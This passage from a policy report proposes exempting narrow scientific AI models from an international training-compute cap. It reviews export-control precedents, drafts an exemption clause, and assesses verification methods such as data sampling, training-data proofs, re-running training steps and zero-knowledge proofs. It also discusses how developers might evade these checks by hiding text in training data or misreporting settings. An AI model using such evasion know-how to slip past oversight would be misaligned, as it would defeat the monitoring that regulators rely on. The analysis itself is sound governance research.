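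The limit on reaction vessels also lets inspectors check capacity, because they can measure a 100-litre vessel without trusting the facility's production records. A facility with only small vessels is poorly suited to making weapons in bulk.

The limits were designed for military arsenals, which held tens of thousands of tonnes, and do much less to stop an assassin. The lethal dose of VX on the skin is about 10 milligrams, so 100 grams contains around 10,000 lethal doses, although spreading them effectively would be very difficult. The limits also apply only to listed chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the Convention's members added them the following year. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, but the limits on research quantities did not apply. Quantity limits also do not help inspectors find factories that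 governments have not declared.

The January 2025 chip rule had a quantity exemption too. Buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau could receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, unless their ultimate owner was based in one of those places. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,840 per chip. Buyers could not avoid the limit by using several suppliers or subsidiaries, because BIS would add up shipments from every exporter to the same ultimate parent company.

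That sounds modest next to the largest data centres, but at 40% utilisation those chips could perform a great deal of training in a year:

1,700 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 21 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The buyer could also add another 1,700 chips the next year. An annual limit alone lets a buyer's total holdings of a durable item grow, which is why the Convention limits both what a country acquires in a year and what it holds at any time.

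### The 2025 rule on model weights

The same rule contained the closest precedent for a compute exemption. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Models with published weights were exempt at any size. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) says that no model met the threshold when the rule came out.

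The threshold could also rise automatically as better models were published. The rule did not control a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If someone published a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be free for export. This seems sensible for chatbots, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that a Chinese company could remove US controls on American models by publishing a good model of its own.

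The mechanism would work badly for science because widely used benchmarks mostly measure general skills such as language, mathematics and programming. A better published chatbot could therefore free a closed genome model of the same size from controls, even if no published model could do what the genome model does. Drafters who want a threshold that moves this way should compare models within the same field.

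BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns in its introduction that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons, but the rule set no lower compute threshold for such models. Evo 2 was far below the rule's general threshold, and was exempt anyway because its developers had published the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, BIS announced that officials would not enforce it and that a formal repeal would follow (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A year later, GAO found that the repeal had not taken place and that the rule was still legally in effect, although people often say the government withdrew it in May 2025 (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Freifeld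 (2026) reported for Reuters that the department had withdrawn a planned rule on AI chip exports in March 2026, the latest setback in its efforts to replace the 2025 framework. Because most of the 2025 rule never operated in practice, there is no evidence of how well its exemptions would have worked.

### When the published work is itself the capability

Exempting publication made sense when publications were mostly descriptions, because someone who read a paper about a reactor still had to build one. But downloading a protein model's parameters gives a person the model itself, which they can run the same day.

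US export law treats some working files differently from ordinary publications. Section 734.7 keeps controls on computer files for making a gun or its frame if someone posts them online ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. Published encryption software also stays controlled unless its source code meets separate conditions. In both cases, lawmakers considered what a file does once someone has it and did not exempt it just because it was published.

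For AI models, an exemption for publication can favour the less cautious developer. Suppose two companies train identical models above the 2025 threshold and find that they can design dangerous viruses. The company that keeps its weights private must apply for a licence to send them to a partner abroad, while the one that publishes them needs no licence. The rule stated that nothing in its conditions for approved data centres should prevent "intentional publication of model weights". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that this would push countries outside the inner group of allies towards open models as an "escape hatch".

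There are still reasonable arguments for the exemption. Governments cannot recall a published model, so controls on later copies achieve little. Outside researchers can examine published models and may find faults that the developer missed. Restrictions might also fail in court. A US appeals court ruled in 2000 that constitutional free-speech protection covers source code, and developers would argue that it covers parameters too. Officials made a similar choice for the voluntary cyber tests in 2026, which cover only closed models. Tech Brew suggests this was partly because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so reviewing those safeguards would mean little.

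These arguments are strong for most models but weak for the few that could cause a catastrophe. Those models have to be checked before publication because nobody can recall them afterward. Johns Hopkins University took a middle position in comments to the Commerce Department, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). The university wanted the government to prepare controls on open models, narrowly designed for severe threats such as biological weapons, but did not ask for any to be imposed at the time.

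Drafters can write separate rules for a scientific paper and for the parameters of the model it describes. Scientists could publish their methods and results freely, as they do now. They could also publish the parameters, unless the model belonged to a class that needed an evaluation first. For a weather model, publishing the parameters is harmless and lets outsiders confirm that the model only forecasts the weather.

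Under a compute cap, though, a promise to publish should not earn an exemption. The cap is meant to stop developers from creating certain systems, and they can publish a system only after creating it. Publication would also make a mistaken exemption worse, because if the supposed scientific model turned out to be a general one, inspectors would have to find every copy.

### Lessons for a compute exemption

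The four kinds of exemption differ greatly in how much officials can confirm for themselves.

| What earns the exemption | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Contracts, and whether the work appeared | The intention to publish, until it happens |
| Purpose | Funding, staff and plans | What the work is really for |
| User | Identity, ownership and premises | What the user does between visits |
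| Quantity | Chips, power, vessels or material at declared sites | That there are no undeclared sites |

A compute exemption needs a test of purpose, since purpose is the only reason to treat a weather model differently from a chatbot. The data and output tests described earlier are safer than relying on a word such as "scientific" or "peaceful". Checks on the user help exclude companies with a record of cheating but should not replace checks on the model.

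A quantity limit may matter most because it still works when the other tests fail. If officials wrongly accept a chatbot as a weather model, the limit at least restricts its size. India's suppliers had no such protection when they found that India defined "peaceful" differently than they did.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on total compute by capping the number of chips, much as the Convention limits reaction vessels. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed all year performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so a project with 320 of them cannot pass 10^25 FLOP in a year, even if it falsifies its records. If the developer can use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on this chip, the cap would have to be 160. An honest developer's chips would run well below these speeds, so it would need more than a year to use its full compute allowance, or permission to use more chips under closer monitoring.

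The Convention restricts nerve agents to grams and kilograms but lets a research laboratory buy as much ordinary solvent as it likes. The strictest limit on a weather model should likewise be the ceiling on text and code suggested earlier. That ceiling is harder to enforce than a limit on total compute, because inspectors cannot tell what data chips process by counting them. They would need samples of the data, and could use the hardware limit as a backstop.

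Both limits should apply to a company together with its subsidiaries, as in the 2025 chip rule. Otherwise a developer could split one large project among several small firms. The 2025 rule is also a useful model for making exemptions expire. It generally limited licences for advanced AI chips to one year instead of the usual four, so officials would have had regular chances to refuse a renewal without first proving a violation.

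## A sample exemption clause, its checks and its results

The clause below would exempt some scientific models from a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It is an illustration based on the earlier findings, and no government has proposed it. "The agency" means whichever body enforces the cap.

| Part | Wording | Earlier finding it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | The model learns only from kinds of data on the agency's list for its field. Text and computer code account for at most 10^22 FLOP of its training. | Models gain general ability mainly from language |
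| 2. Outputs | The model produces only physical quantities, structures or biological sequences. It produces no language, code or commands to other software or equipment. | A model that can write or plan is no longer narrow |
| 3. Ceiling | Total training compute is at most 10^25 FLOP. | A limit on quantity still works when officials misjudge a purpose, as India's suppliers did |
| 4. Hazards | The model does not learn from restricted data on dangerous pathogens. It does not both propose new molecules and score them for toxicity or explosive power. | A drug generator proposed nerve agents within hours |
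| 5. Counting | Both compute limits cover every operation in the model's training history. This includes inherited parameters, parts joined by training, and models whose text or code it learned from. | Developers can split one project into many runs |
| 6. Expiry | Approval lasts one year and lapses if the developer refuses an inspection. After that the developer may run the model but not train it further. | One-year licences let officials refuse a renewal without proving a violation |

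A model that fails any part stays under the general cap, so its developer can still train it with up to 10^24 FLOP. The exemption lifts only the cap, so the developer's other duties still apply.

### Inspection before and during training

Scher and colleagues describe a suitable inspection, though they wrote it for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before training starts, the developer reports its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and gives the treaty's staff supervised access to all the data. If the access is inadequate, the technical body can refuse the run. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training. The draft requires only unspecified "oversight" for exempt runs above the cap, so a drafter would have to extend these rules to cover them.

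Inspectors cannot look through 300 terabytes of weather records, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a developer declares that a 10^25 FLOP weather model will learn from no text, then hides enough English in the data to take up 10^23 FLOP. That is ten times the limit in Part 1 and 1% of the run. If inspectors pick 300 training examples at random, weighted by the compute each one uses, their chance of finding some text is:

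1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The developer might disguise the text, for example as DNA letters. Simple codes leave patterns that software can detect, because some letters and words are much more common than others. Strong encryption would remove the patterns, but then the model could not learn English from the data. A more serious weakness is that inspectors see only the data the developer shows them.

The technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Inspectors could therefore test whether a supposed protein model understands English before most of the compute has been used. The body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

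### Proving what a model learned from

Inspectors need evidence from the training itself to find out whether the declared data produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks in which the developer keeps a record of its data, code and checkpoints, and inspectors look for signs that the record is false.

One check fixes the order of the training data in advance. Software turns the whole dataset into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the data. If the developer later substitutes a more harmless dataset, the new hash gives a different order, which will not match the checkpoints saved during training.

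Another check uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has not. The inspector measures this effect on a sample of the data around each checkpoint. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the effect is missing or too weak. When the inspector samples 1% of the data, these first two checks need about 1.3% of the compute used in training.

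The inspector can also retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results, allowing for small random differences between chips. This is the most convincing check, but it takes too much compute to apply to the whole run.

In experiments, the checks exposed invented checkpoints and records that combined two different runs. Undeclared additions are the main worry for an exemption, and they are harder to detect because an inspector cannot test whether a model remembers data that nobody has disclosed. However, when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one of the run's 18 segments, the parameters changed unusually sharply, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem. In a 10^25 FLOP run with 18 segments, hiding 10^23 FLOP of text in one segment would make that segment about 18% larger, so the inspector would have a good chance of noticing. A developer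 could hide 10^22 FLOP more easily, but Part 1 allows that much text anyway.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss modest additions to a few segments, and that a developer might hide larger ones by misreporting its training settings. They tested only language models. Their main experiment used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the shortcut rule, roughly 1/150,000 of the cap.

They warn that the memory check may need changes for models that go through a small dataset many times, as weather models often do. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because nobody knows the data in advance.

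### Re-running parts of the training

Scher and colleagues would let their technical body re-run declared work, among other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international control of AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows how an auditor can check a long run by sampling a few steps. The developer seals its records before the auditor picks steps at random, so it cannot correct the records of those steps afterwards. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten.

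For a long run, the number of random checks an auditor needs depends on the share of steps that are false and hardly at all on the total number of steps. If 10% are false, 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 1% are false, the auditor needs about 300 for the same chance.

The auditor can concentrate on steps that look unusual, but this doesn't always save time. In fine-tuning experiments, Xia and colleagues found that this approach cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the false steps used a different learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. When the false steps were skipped updates, it could make the audit 38% longer. Random checks seem safer for an exemption, because inspectors do not know which trick to expect.

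Re-running also requires suitable chips. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on its own chips, so inspectors might have to rent hardware from the company they were checking. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment, saving checkpoints more often, until the stretches between checkpoints are short enough for the inspector to repeat.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest re-run rarely gives identical parameters, and the differences can hide a small deception. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model in a way that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The training took about five times as much chip time as a conventional run. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which comes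 to about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the shortcut rule, or 1/260 of the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates methods based on re-running as needing research and development.

A successful re-run confirms the declared work but does not rule out a secret second run in the same data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This method could expose hidden work, but it would not show whether the declared model meets the clause.

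*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds less demanding checks for consistency. One is whether the model's performance improves from one checkpoint to the next roughly as scaling laws predict. Inspectors would first need reliable scaling laws for the model's field, and biology mostly lacks them.

### Tests on the finished model

Some developers will have no training records, for example because they built on an old public model. Inspectors can then try membership tests, which use a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a particular example. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result does not prove the example was absent from the training set, and that such tests cannot identify the full set.

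In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) found that leading tests fail when auditors have no samples of the kind of data they are looking for. Another method correctly identified up to 11 times as many training examples. This matters for Part 4 because an agency would not want to give many inspectors samples of restricted pathogen data.

Some language models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, offer another clue because they learn to join common combinations of letters. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order in which a tokenizer learned these combinations to estimate the shares of different languages and code in the tokenizer's training data. That could reveal English in a supposed protein model. But the developer may have trained the tokenizer and the model on different data, and a weather model that works with grids of numbers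 has no tokenizer.

Inspectors can also test for language directly by training a copy of the finished model on a little English and comparing how fast it learns with a fresh model of the same design. In the experiments described earlier, artificial data made models learn text 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. If a supposed protein model learned ten times as fast, its training probably included text. At 10^20 FLOP per model, the comparison would cost about $400.

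Before relying on this test, the agency should try it on models whose training data it knows. A developer might train a model so that the test misses its knowledge of English. For a weather model, inspectors would have to replace the parts that take in and produce maps, so the result would be harder to interpret.

A developer that wants to keep its parameters secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify a claim without seeing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to a fixed set of parameters before the auditor chooses the test. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for language models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof covers the model's test score but not its training data.

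### What the checks cost

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million at the prices used earlier. The most expensive check in the table is a zero-knowledge proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step this way costs about 1,000 times as much as the step itself.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
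| Inspection of data and code | What the declared material contains | The developer may use other data | Little, but much staff time |
| Data-order and memory checks | That the model learned from the declared data | Weak against undeclared additions | $260,000 |
| Re-running 1% of the steps | That those steps match the record | May miss a few false steps | $200,000 |
| Exactly repeatable training | The same, with no allowance for rounding | Slows the whole run | $80 million |
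| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | That training followed the record, without revealing the data | Impractical at this size | $20 billion |
| Language test afterwards | Whether the model learns English suspiciously fast | The developer may have hidden the ability | Hundreds of dollars |

Inspection, the data-order and memory checks, and a limited re-run together add less than 3% to the computing bill. Any developer able to pay for the training can afford this, so the agency could reasonably charge the applicant for it. Exactly repeatable training would make most scientific projects too expensive.

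### Trade secrets and patient data

A weather model trained on public archives raises few secrecy problems, but a drug company's measurements are valuable to its rivals, and a hospital's genome data belong to patients who may never have agreed to let a foreign inspector see them.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the facility logs access to sensitive data, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. These rules are meant to protect information such as health records and trade secrets. But the technical body also shares information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so a company might reasonably fear that a rival would benefit. The drafter could instead require staff to keep the information to themselves unless they found a violation.

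Choi and colleagues' method requires the inspector to have the data, the code and the parameters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to run similar checks privately, on a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads its material, the computers run the checks, and the inspector receives only hashes and the result.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such a facility could be hard to secure and some of the information may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Software in a sealed facility could search patient records for hidden text without anyone reading them. Doctors' notes would count as text, so a model trained on many of them would soon reach the limit in Part 1.

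### Who could do the work

The agency would have few applications at first. ESM3 and Evo 2 are the only narrow scientific models discussed so far that clearly exceed 10^24 FLOP. For each application, the agency would need a scientist from the field and someone who can read training code, neither employed by the applicant.

The treaty's own inspectors are the obvious choice to carry out the checks. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A similar arrangement could work at the few data centres that train exempt models.

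Private auditors are another possibility. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that trusted third parties, legally bound to secrecy, check that a developer used only data from a public trust. Donaghy and colleagues would divide the work among many volunteers, each repeating a few steps. Using volunteers could suit a weather agency that published its data, but not a hospital.

### Six models under the clause

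Most scientific models today are below the cap and need no exemption. The table therefore also shows how the clause would apply if each developer wanted to train a successor of the same kind with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Compute today, in FLOP | Verdict today | Verdict on the successor | Part that decides on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model (WeatherNext 3) | 2.8 × 10^23 | No exemption needed | Exempt | Part 3: below the ceiling |
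| Climate hybrid (NeuralGCM) | Unknown, probably under 10^24 | Probably no exemption needed | Exempt | Part 5: below the ceiling even with the physics in each training step |
| Protein language model (ESM3) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Exempt, if its data were public | Exempt, if its data are public | Part 4: no restricted pathogen data |
| Text and proteins (Galactica) | 3.2 × 10^23 | No exemption needed | Refused | Part 1: too much text |
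| Crystal generator (MatterGen) | Probably under 10^22 | No exemption needed | Exempt | Part 2: produces only structures |
| Small molecule generator (toxicity experiment) | Under 10^20 | No exemption needed | Refused | Part 4: proposes molecules and scores their toxicity |

Only ESM3 clearly needs the exemption at its present size. The verdicts on the successors also depend on honest declarations. An inspector who accepted a false account of the training data could exempt a model like Galactica, although its written answers should reveal under Part 2 that it doesn't qualify.

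### Useful models that the clause refuses

Suppose a university wants to train a protein-design model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and use 5% of that on text, so that scientists can describe the protein they need in English. The text takes 10^23 FLOP, ten times the limit. Part 1 therefore excludes the model, even though it produces only protein sequences and might help someone find a medicine.

Raising the text limit to 10^23 FLOP would admit it, but would leave no safety margin if transfer gave a tenfold gain, which is the pessimistic case. It seems better to start with 10^22 FLOP and raise the limit later if language tests show little transfer. Until then, scientists could use a separate chatbot to translate their requests.

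Part 4 also denies the exemption to a large vaccine model that needs restricted virus data. The drafter could let the agency exempt such a model on condition that it passes a safety evaluation before release. Vaccine researchers would benefit, but someone could steal a dangerous model during the evaluation. The developer can train a vaccine model of up to 10^24 FLOP without the exemption, so denying it may do little harm for now.

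### Risky models that pass

No change to the clause would stop the small molecule generator. It used at least 10,000 times less compute than the cap, so its developer never needs to apply for an exemption. Checks on users and on orders for molecules suit that risk better.

A large protein model trained on public data passes Part 4, even though public protein databases include viral proteins. The drafter could exclude models trained on any viral sequence from the exemption, but developers would then have to filter their data, and the models would be worse at some vaccine work. Someone could still download a filtered model and add the missing data cheaply, as scientists did with Evo. Excluding only models trained on restricted data seems better, as long as officials keep the restricted list up to date.

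The wording on toxicity is also a compromise. If Part 4 excluded only generators "designed to produce toxic molecules", ordinary drug generators would qualify for the exemption, and a user could redirect them as in the toxicity experiment. Under the present wording, large versions of both are excluded. This strictness has almost no downside today because chemistry models are so far below the cap, but officials should reconsider it if an honest drug developer ever needs more than 10^24 FLOP.

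The worst error would be to approve a disguised chatbot, which Part 3 would limit to ten times the general cap. A ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would lower that limit to three times the cap and still allow ESM3 and Evo 2, but it would exclude every successor in the table, including the weather model. Since no known weather model yet needs more than 10^24 FLOP, the agency could start with the lower ceiling and raise it for weather when a developer shows that a larger run would improve forecasts.
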